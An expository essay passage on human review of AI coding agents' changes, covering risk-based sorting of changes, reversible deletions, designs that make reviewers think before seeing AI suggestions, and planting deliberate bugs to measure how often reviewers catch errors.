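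Sorting matters this much because some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose that each change has a 10% chance of a serious error and that reading finds 60% of errors. If an error in the deletion job wastes 3,000 minutes, 18 minutes of reading saves 180 minutes on average. If a wrong chart wastes 60 minutes, 90 minutes of reading saves less than 4.

A developer can also sort a change into the wrong level. The label that shows how full a course is belongs above level 1 because it runs on the page where students enroll, but a developer in a hurry would put it in level 1 because it looks harmless. A fixed rule, such as "anything on the enrollment page gets at least level 2", is safer than a quick judgment based on the agent's description. The developer could also read a random level 1 change now and then to see whether the rules work.

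Sometimes it is easier to make a mistake reversible than to read the code. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* recommends that teams limit the damage a failure can do, detect it quickly and recover automatically. If the deletion job hid the records for 90 days before deleting them, someone in the finance office would have time to report the mistake. This wouldn't work for the grades, because their exposure can't be undone once a stranger has seen them.

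Osmani, Monperrus, and Yang and colleagues all favor some version of this approach. But the benchmarks measure what AI reviewers find, not whether a team that sorts its changes lets fewer errors through.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

People and AI together might catch 82.1% if people review as well with AI as they did alone, but they may not. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to minor problems. The developers found more of these but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

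One remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some people had to decide before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, but they still accepted some.

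Participants caught more errors with the designs that reduced over-reliance the most but gave those designs the worst ratings, whereas people in several of the preview studies liked the new tool better but didn't reliably catch more errors. A company that chose a design by user satisfaction would have rejected the ones that worked. Those designs also gave a larger benefit to people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help least.

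In code review, the tool could hide the AI's comments until the reviewer has written their own. Before showing any steps of a plan, it could ask the developer to name two cases that might go wrong. The enrollment developer might then think of a course without seats. This takes time, and people who must do it for every change will probably start typing anything to get past the question. It makes more sense for the few changes at level 3.

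### Planting errors on purpose

Airports face a similar problem, since a screener may look at X-ray images of bags for years without seeing a bomb. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people doing a laboratory search task missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Many airports therefore use software that sometimes adds a fake weapon to the image of a real bag. The screener then learns that it was a test, and the airport can measure how often its screeners notice the fakes.

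A team could do the same with code. A program would insert a bug into a copy of an agent's change, record whether the reviewer objects, then reveal the bug and discard the copy. This directly measures whether reviewers notice bugs, while approval rates and streak audits give only indirect evidence. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used the same idea once with paid testers, but a team would do it continuously with its own reviewers.

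Planted errors could also give people a reason to keep reading. In the earlier example, reading was worthwhile only if more than 11% of outputs contained a serious error. If agents make such errors in 2% of changes and the team plants one in another 10%, then 12% of changes will contain an error, which is above that threshold. But finding a planted error prevents no harm, so the team has to reward it in some other way, for instance by recognizing the people who find them.

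Measuring one person's detection rate takes a long time because it requires many planted bugs. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could be from about 39% to 78%. If the reviewer finds 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. Measuring a whole team therefore makes more sense than ranking its members, who might also resent being tested in secret.

The planted bugs have to resemble the mistakes agents make. If the program only inserts divisions by zero, reviewers will learn to look for those, and the team will get an inflated score that doesn't include the finance office's records.
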